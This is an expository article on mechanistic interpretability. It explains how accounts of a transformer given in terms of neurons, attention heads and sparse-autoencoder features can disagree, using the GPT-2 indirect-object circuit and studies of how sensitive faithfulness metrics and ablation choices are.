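# When explanations of one neural network at different levels of detail disagree

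## The units in which a model can be explained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. A researcher picks a behavior, such as a language model continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. It is not obvious what should count as a part. One team may explain the behavior with a few attention heads, another with a couple of hundred neurons, and a third with features that a separate network has learned from the network being studied. Their explanations often differ. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, complained that researchers often leave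 their basic causal units undefined.

### The residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer then makes two additions to the stream, one from an attention block and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. If r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the MLP output, then

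r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token, and the model turns these into probabilities.

Blocks affect one another only through this running sum. A block "reads" from the stream by applying a matrix to it and "writes" by adding its result. Whatever an early layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Only the heads carry information between token positions; the MLP block handles each position separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that the usual textbook presentation, which concatenates the heads' outputs into one vector, is algebraically the same as running every head alone and summing the results, so it makes sense to speak of what a single head contributes.

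The residual stream has no natural axes. One could rotate it, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything. The longer vector inside an MLP block does have natural axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. The block multiplies its input by one matrix to produce this vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and then multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the width of the stream. Rotating the longer vector would change what the nonlinear function does to it.

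### Neuron, component, direction, feature

A neuron is one coordinate of that longer vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. It adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of the studies use, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe neuron 8079 in layer 23 of the model's chat version, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They ran the model on 50 questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling this one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

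Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" differently, for any coordinate of a layer's or block's output. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, scores MLP blocks at their output by default and offers the hidden activations as a finer option. On subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times fewer hidden activations than output coordinates to account for the behavior equally well. An older paper's finding against "neurons" may therefore apply to output coordinates rather than hidden activations.

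A component is a whole attention head or a whole MLP block. The best-known example is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Priya Raman, then when "Priya" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "Raman" and makes it more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues found these heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

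A direction is a line in activation space along which the network represents some quantity. In word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a gender direction, and adding it to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Each neuron's axis is also a direction, but most directions that researchers study combine many neurons.

Features here are units that researchers learn from a model's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE maps an activation vector to a much longer vector of "latents", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero latent. A transcoder has a similar form but learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a forum post on Anthropic's work with its Claude Sonnet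 model, gives the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of a concept with its own feature. Such features respond across languages and in images as well as text, and Anthropic's researchers could change the model's answers by turning them up or down. Both tools are separate from the model and only approximate it, and the approximation has its own defects.

### Why researchers turned to learned features

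Neurons were the obvious first unit, and some were easy to interpret. Others seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In a famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. The forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model in which each neuron fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored zero.

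The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions if few of the properties occur at once. Suppose a network uses a single dimension to store property A as +1 and property B as −1, and two units read the stored value. The first unit outputs the value if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the second does the same after flipping the value's sign. If only A is present, the readout is (1, 0). If only B is present, it is (0, 1). If both are present, the stored values cancel and the network loses both properties. If each property occurs independently in one of every thousand inputs, both occur together in only one of every million, so the benefit of representing a second property outweighs the rare loss.

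Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to represent five properties in two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the properties were rarer, it stored the extra ones too, in directions that were not all perpendicular, which caused some interference. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons, so it is a broader idea than polysemanticity. If it is common in language models, a neuron's activation is a blend of several things, and separating them requires a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons. SAEs are an attempt to learn that dictionary.

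In late 2026, researchers disputed the diagnosis. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the standard examples, and that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata notes that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write rather than what makes them fire, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass of one Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

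*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that appeared within weeks, held 23 models to the same 2.9% budget. It found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. This does not refute the one-job claim, but it means that a full account of a large model's prediction, written in neurons, could be very long. Toy networks can superpose, but how much of the untidiness of real neurons comes from superposition is an open question again.

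### Circuits

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is hypothesized to produce a behavior. Its nodes are units and its edges are causal influences between them. The definition does not specify what the units are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the standard example, in which Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and traced the answer "Mary" to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others keep attention off the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining one to the output. The units in this circuit are components, whereas Arora and colleagues built a circuit of neurons for the question about Dallas. From 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched the categories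 that Anthropic researchers had earlier found in another model using transcoder features.

Calling an explanation "circuit-level" does not specify its granularity unless the nodes are also specified. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studies circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, of neurons and, for one model, of SAE features on the same tasks, and found that a circuit's stability across examples depended on the type of node. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) introduces a method that selects nodes at several granularities (blocks, heads and neurons) in a single optimization. The number of nodes also depends on convention. Arora and colleagues count one neuron at two token positions as two nodes, but another study may count it as one.

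### Ablation, patching and attribution

Researchers test whether a unit matters by changing it and observing the effect on the output. Ablation, which removes the unit's contribution, has three common forms. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on some other input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on plural subjects and 1 on singular ones, with an average of 3. On a plural prompt, zero ablation lowers the activation by 5, mean ablation lowers it by 2, and resampling from a singular prompt lowers it by 4. The three methods can therefore disagree about how much the neuron matters. Zero ablation has the further problem that the rest of the network may never receive a 0 from that neuron in normal operation.

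Activation patching copies a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. One records a head's output on "The parent", pastes it into the run on "The parents", and checks whether the model now leans toward "is". If it does, the head carries information about number. Mueller and colleagues write the quantity behind all these experiments as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

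Here m is the output measure, x the input, z the unit, z₁ its natural value and z₂ the value that the experimenter forces on it. Ablation and patching differ in where z₂ comes from. (Interchange interventions, which test a simpler model of the computation, use the same kind of swap.)

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so ablating them one at a time on every prompt is slow. Gradient-based attribution estimates the effects of all these ablations together. It takes the gradient, which is the change in the output per small change in a neuron's activation, and multiplies it by the amount the ablation would change that activation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, score a neuron by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, which takes one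 forward and one backward pass.

The estimate assumes that the network responds linearly, so it is inaccurate where the response is nonlinear. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient at several points between the old and new values. Arora and colleagues preferred RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the given input and needs only one backward pass. With either method, the scores only produce a shortlist, which still has to be tested by ablation in the original model.

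### Faithfulness, completeness, necessity, sufficiency

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behavior when run alone, that is, with everything outside it ablated. To put a number on this, one chooses a measure m. For subject–verb agreement it is usually the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. One then averages m over a set of prompts for the full model M, for the circuit C alone, and for the model with every node ablated, written ∅:

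faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the full model scores "are" 4.0 higher than "is", the fully ablated model 0.5 higher, and the circuit alone 3.3 higher. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model kept. If the rest still scores "are" 1.2 higher, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. Confusingly, lower completeness is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because none of the behavior should remain once the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out units that work against the behavior.

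A group of units is necessary for a behavior if removing the group disrupts the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior survives when the group is kept and its competitors are removed. Shilov and colleagues tested both, by zero ablation, on six Llama neurons in six different layers that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the six neurons changes the model's top choice after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The researchers measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Over a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. To test sufficiency, they kept the six neurons and four others that ranked among the top five in their layer by attribution score on more than a fifth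 of all prompts. Removing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers gave 0.053.

The ten neurons are sufficient only relative to those six layers, because the attention heads and the MLP blocks of the other 26 layers ran as usual. The result therefore doesn't show that ten neurons produce the behavior alone. If the six layers' MLP blocks did nothing for these prompts, any neurons would appear sufficient, so Shilov and colleagues also checked that removing those blocks, except for the four neurons they had set aside, caused damage (a median of 3.15).

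A group of neurons can be necessary even when no single member is. Removing all six neurons produces a mean divergence of 4.56, but removing any one of them produces a divergence of only 0.06 to 0.07. This is true even of a neuron in layer 14 that provides most of the group's effect when it is the only one left. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Other groups are less redundant, and in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

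Two accounts of the same behavior disagree if they predict different outputs for some input or intervention, whether or not anyone has tried it. A list of attention heads and a list of neurons need not disagree, since the heads may supply what the neurons act on. To find out whether they do, we have to specify which units in one account correspond to which units in the other.

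## Working out what two explanations disagree about

Papers seldom state their predictions in a comparable form, so reconciling two explanations starts with rewriting both. Each rewritten version lists the behavior, the inputs covered, the units, the interventions that support the explanation, and what it predicts for an intervention that nobody has tried. The next step is to look for an intervention on which the two explanations predict different outputs.

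A behavior always belongs to a particular model, so an account of a Pythia model and a different account of GPT-2 may both be right. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compared models from these two open families on a single task. Their score is close to 1 when two models can't be told apart by their internal representations. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 or more, and pairs from different families averaged 0.13.

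Papers often leave out the last item, the untried intervention. Tests a team has already run are a poor way to choose between two accounts, because the team built its account to fit them. Passing a test can also be weak evidence, because even randomly initialised models have passed one on a task that researchers thought they understood.

If the search finds no intervention on which the accounts differ, one may simply add detail to the other. "This head passes on a position" and "this head passes on whether the name came before or after 'and'" can both be true, so nobody has to choose between them. The detailed statement fits fewer models, so the two are not equivalent, at least by the standard of Sun and Toneva, who treat two interpretations as the same only if every model that implements one also implements the other.

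The explanations may instead cover different inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets and then kept only four dimensions of the vectors that control attention. The simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but their predictions diverged on new structures, which the original handled nearly perfectly. An explanation based on those four dimensions would have looked correct if tested only on familiar structures.

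Two explanations can also differ because they answer different questions. One researcher might train a classifier to predict from a head's output whether the subject is singular or plural, while another ablates the head and finds that the model still produces the same verb. The head's output contains the information, but the model's choice of verb doesn't depend on the information in that head.

If none of this applies, the explanations contradict each other. They predict different outputs for the same intervention on the same inputs, so at least one is wrong. Readers have to make this judgment separately for each claim, because two papers can agree on most points and contradict each other on one.

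### The indirect-object circuit

One example is indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, does this. The prompts came from 15 templates, each used in two name orders: BABA, as in the example, and ABBA, which starts "When Mary and John". Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

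They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, drops any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining name. To find the heads responsible, they worked backward from the output with path patching, which swaps a head's activation only along chosen routes to later parts of the network. The heads they called S-Inhibition heads (S for "subject") steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These rely on duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect the repetition at the second "John".

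The S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid (T) and one about which position to avoid (P). Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P and T are 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing only the position signal should give −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name.

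The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and eight of the heads are backups. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when the researchers set every other head to its average over similar sentences with three different names. To check for name movers they had missed, they removed all three known ones together. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A smaller circuit without the backup heads matches the intact model just as well, so faithfulness scores alone don't justify including them. But the smaller circuit wrongly predicts a larger drop when the name movers are removed.

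Even the larger circuit fails some tests of this kind. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and removing the worst set produced a gap of 3.09 logits between the two. They could not say what the heads in these sets had in common.

Four of the backup heads attended to the right name and copied it much as name movers do, even before the researchers removed anything. A study of what heads copy would list them with the name movers, but a study of what the intact model's output depends on might leave them out, because the two studies address different questions.

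### What learned features added

Wang and colleagues guessed that the position signal encoded the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. As evidence, they reported that adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference. But adding words there doesn't change the distance, so the result only rules out absolute position.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. They ablated the features in layer 5 one at a time and found three that mattered for the task. All three fired on repeated names that had appeared earlier just before or after "and". This suggested that the model tracks which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

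| | Wang and colleagues, with their guess about distance | Kissane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | GPT-2 small prefers the name that occurs once | The same |
| Inputs | 15 templates, both name orders | Sentences of the same form, both name orders |
| Units | Attention heads | SAE features of attention-layer outputs |
| Supporting interventions | Path patching, mean ablation, swapped S-Inhibition outputs | Zero ablation of single features |
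| Prediction | Changing the distance between the two "John"s disrupts the signal | Changing the distance does little, but replacing "and" disrupts the signal |

The last row gives the deciding experiment, which Kissane and colleagues ran without using the SAEs. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from a different sentence. In one test, the new sentence had other names and extra words at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

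The guess about distance was therefore wrong. The reading in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), that the signal marks the first or second name in the sentence, does little better. On the original prompts, this is indistinguishable from marking which side of "and" a name is on, but it predicts that "alongside" should do no harm. Since "alongside" also changes the grammar of the sentence, the model may be responding either to the word "and" itself or to the two names forming a pair.

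For the rest of the circuit, the features mostly add detail. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) built a circuit from SAE features and matched its parts to name movers, S-Inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads. Its S-Inhibition group includes head 7.6 (layer 7, head 6), which Wang and colleagues did not list. Ablating that head's effect on the name movers would show whether this small difference is a real disagreement.

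Kissane and colleagues also estimate that about 90% of the model's heads do several unrelated jobs. Head 10.2, one of the backup heads, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses. Calling it a backup name mover is correct for the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, and the other descriptions cover different inputs.

### Marr's levels are not granularity

"Level" can refer to a way of analyzing a system or to a place in a hierarchy of wholes and parts. Confusing the two can lead someone to call the account in terms of heads "high-level" and the account in terms of features "low-level", and to conclude that they cannot conflict. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three ways to analyze a system that processes information: what it computes and why (the task), what representations and steps it uses (the algorithm), and what parts carry them out (the implementation).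 Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, give Marr's example of an adding machine. Its task is addition, and whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals is a question about the algorithm. They stress that Marr was not ranking wholes above their parts.

In *Levels*, Craver recommends asking what kind of item a given set of levels ranks. Levels of granularity rank units by how finely they divide a network, while Marr's levels rank questions about the network. One can ask what steps a group of heads carries out, and ask the same about a group of features.

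For the indirect-object circuit, the task is to name the person who is not the subject, which makes sense because people rarely give things to themselves. The algorithm is the three steps, and the heads implement them. The finding about "and" came from finer units, but it changed the account of the algorithm because it changed which cue the model is thought to use to tell the names apart. The guess about distance and the first-or-second-name reading, by contrast, concern signals from the same heads and differ only about the algorithm.

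*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) urges interpretability researchers to use Marr's levels when they design and discuss studies. The levels help to separate questions, but they don't tell a reader which units a study used. They are also not always easy to apply. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without interpreting a trained network, one can only make the trivial statement that its vectors are the representations and its forward pass is the algorithm. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) called the scheme promising but misleading.

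### One circuit or two families

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts, whereas Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method starts with a head that attends from one token to another, and splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. It removes the most important contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

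In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two families, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. The wording of the template made little difference, though it mattered more in Pythia-160M. Head 9.9, a name mover, appears in both families but receives very different signals in each. On BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the right name with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". On ABBA prompts, where the right name comes first, head 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about sequence and repetition.

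Much of this is compatible with the original circuit. The position to avoid differs between the two orders, so the position signal should change too. The per-prompt circuits mostly fill in detail that averaging had hidden. They also explain something somewhat different, which is why a head attended where it did. A contribution could control a head's attention without affecting the final answer, although Franco and colleagues found that removing the signals often did affect performance. They consider the labels suggestive rather than conclusive, and their method does not trace the inputs to the MLP blocks.

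The claim that the model relies on a parallel pair only in BABA prompts may contradict Kissane and colleagues, who describe one cue, which side of "and" a name is on, for both orders. If the claim is right, replacing "and" with "alongside" should do more damage in BABA prompts than in ABBA prompts. If the same cue serves both orders, the damage should be similar.

The model could have a single mechanism even though there are two families. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different edges, but a circuit found on one group of words generally worked on the others. The same tests did detect a difference in models trained to follow two different rules. Makou and colleagues did not test for differences between token positions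 or between features inside a component, which is where the differences in head 9.9 might lie. The corresponding test for GPT-2 small would be to run the ABBA circuit on BABA prompts and the BABA circuit on ABBA prompts.

### Prompts on which the circuit fails

If the model follows the three steps, it should have no name left to output when both names occur twice in the prompt. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. When they ran the 26-head circuit alone, it did better than the full model.

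| Prompt | Full model, logit difference | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit's advantage comes from the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the heads that detect repetition. Ablating all other routes removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit always avoids "John", whereas the full model has to process both repetitions.

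Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits for these prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra edges for each extra "Mary". The old and new circuits do not conflict, because they cover different inputs. But the three-step algorithm, taken as a general account of how the model identifies indirect objects, does conflict with the results. Wang and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. When they added a similar sentence, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time. They noted that the S-Inhibition heads then also attended to the repeated "Mary", which their analysis did not cover.

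uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found failures on ordinary prompts from the original task. They ran the circuit with resampling ablation on a million pairs of sentences, taking the values for everything outside the circuit from the second sentence in each pair. In the worst case, the prompt was "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". Many of the other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. These results contradict the claim that the circuit can stand in for the model on every prompt of this type. They do not contradict the 87% figure, which is an average.

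The size of the failure depends heavily on the second sentence. Over all pairs, the mean KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's was 5.15. When the second sentence had the same place and object as the first, the mean was 0.59, although the circuit still did very badly on a few prompts. Wang and colleagues had instead used averages over sentences from the same template. Some of the apparent disagreement about this circuit therefore comes from the way researchers ran it. One later project repeated the analysis of this task in 15,840 variants to find out how much such choices matter.

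## Ruling out disagreement caused by the method

Suppose one team explains a behavior with attention heads, another explains it with neurons, and the two explanations conflict. The difference in units could cause the conflict, but the teams probably also used different ablations, prompts and rules for deciding which units to keep, and any of these could cause it too. The first step in finding the cause is to compare analyses that use the same units. If two neuron analyses differ as much as a neuron analysis and a head analysis do, the conflict between the teams is little evidence that granularity matters.

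Results from *CircuitKIT* show how much the method can matter. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.2 1B, a circuit of neurons scored 0.24 under zero ablation, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero. A coarser circuit of heads and MLP blocks scored 0.35, but this 0.11 gap disappeared under activation patching, where both circuits scored a perfect 1.00. Choosing the neurons with a cruder gradient estimate lowered the neuron circuit's zero-ablation score from 0.24 to −0.35, a drop of 0.59.

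Published studies can have the same problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditing standards, citing two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one behavior. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made direct comparison impossible.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score depends on the test as well as on the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

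- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole nodes, single edges or entire paths
- what value to substitute
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues also retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects, which had scored 87% with mean ablation of whole nodes at selected token positions. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes at those positions gave a median score well over 100%. Scores fell when they took the substitute values from single prompts instead of averages, and fell again when they ablated at every position. Some variants scored below 0%.

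A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first would have given them a substantially higher score.

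Some of this variation arises because different ablation methods test different things, so two different circuits can both be correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a written program, so its workings were known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one of its edges only to learn each character's position. The fifth character is fifth in every input, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another input does no harm, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero erases the position and breaks the program, so under zero ablation the edge belongs in the circuit. In the indirect-object task, zero ablation identifies everything the model needs to produce the right name, including whatever makes it produce a name at all, while mean ablation over similar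 sentences identifies only what selects the right name.

Changing the ablation method can drastically change a result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits with activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for a task involving Python documentation scored 0.00, while a third scored 0.92. But some results hold when the ablation method changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads to find backups, and its ranking was stable whether the replacement values were zeros, means, samples from other prompts or random noise.

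### The same analysis in 15,840 versions

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far such choices change the conclusion that an analyst would report. The model was GPT-2 small, the task was indirect objects, and the circuits consisted of edges between heads and MLP blocks. Mahale varied seven things:

- the method for scoring edges
- the ablation
- the source of the corrupted prompts
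- the measure of success
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the form of the prompts
- the random seed, which selected the prompts

Every option came from published code, and Mahale registered the plan in advance. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. More than half of those produced no circuit that met the threshold. The other 7,561 each yielded a claim.

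A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, modeled on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The statement says which layers dominate the circuit and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. If N analyses yield statements and n_c of them yield statement c, the chance that two analyses differ is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

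F was 73.2%. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%, where overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

| Statement | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four others | 9.0% |

Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other. They may conflict less than they seem to, because layer is correlated with circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and 84% of the distributed ones were "early" while 74% of the sparse ones were "late". The model needs early heads to detect the repeated name and late heads to copy the other one, so small and large circuits could emphasize different stages of the same mechanism.

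Circuit size does not explain all of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Pairs of random edge sets disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the methods do find something, but not reliably enough to justify reporting only "late layers".

No single choice accounts for F. Fixing the measure of success lowered it to 59.4%, and fixing the ablation lowered it only to 70.1%. By contrast, the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, and the measure of success for under 1%. A standard designed to make circuits look alike could therefore leave the reported conclusions almost as unstable as before.

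Mahale proposes that a claim should be filed only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible analyses that give the commonest claim, and α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. With α = 0.05, the commonest claim must hold a share of at least 95%. Here it held 41.1%, which fails even with α = 0.2. The vaguest version of the statement, which had only two possible values, reached 72.9% and also failed.

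The rule is sensible as a minimum requirement, but it measures agreement rather than truth. Random sets of 1,000 or more edges all produced the same statement, so they would pass at any α. The result also depends on the choice of analyses. One measure of success nearly always met the threshold, and it supplied 52% of the claims in the final pool.

The study also has only one author and tests one small model on one task. When it appeared in August 2026, Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it. The 73.2% shouldn't be treated as an error rate for circuit research in general.

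### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap between circuits would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. To test this, Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied only the words in their copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, which made five conditions. They found three circuits per condition in each of five models, for a total of 75 Pythia circuits.

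The extraction method, ACDC, tests each edge in turn by replacing its value with the one it has on a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the output barely changes. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, but circuits from the same band, extracted with fresh prompts, overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference between a "rare-word circuit" and a "common-word circuit" would therefore have appeared without any change in word frequency.

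Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining difference mattered by starting from the edges common to all five conditions and adding those specific to one band. If the added edges were specialized, they should help mainly on that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialized but their functions do not differ accordingly. Whole circuits were still not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges of the others.

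A failure to find specialization means little if the test could not have detected it, so the researchers also ran the test on models known to specialize. They trained ten small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Six models learned both rules and, according to separate ablations, used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for the table. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect a clean division between two mechanisms, though it might still miss a subtler one in a pretrained model.

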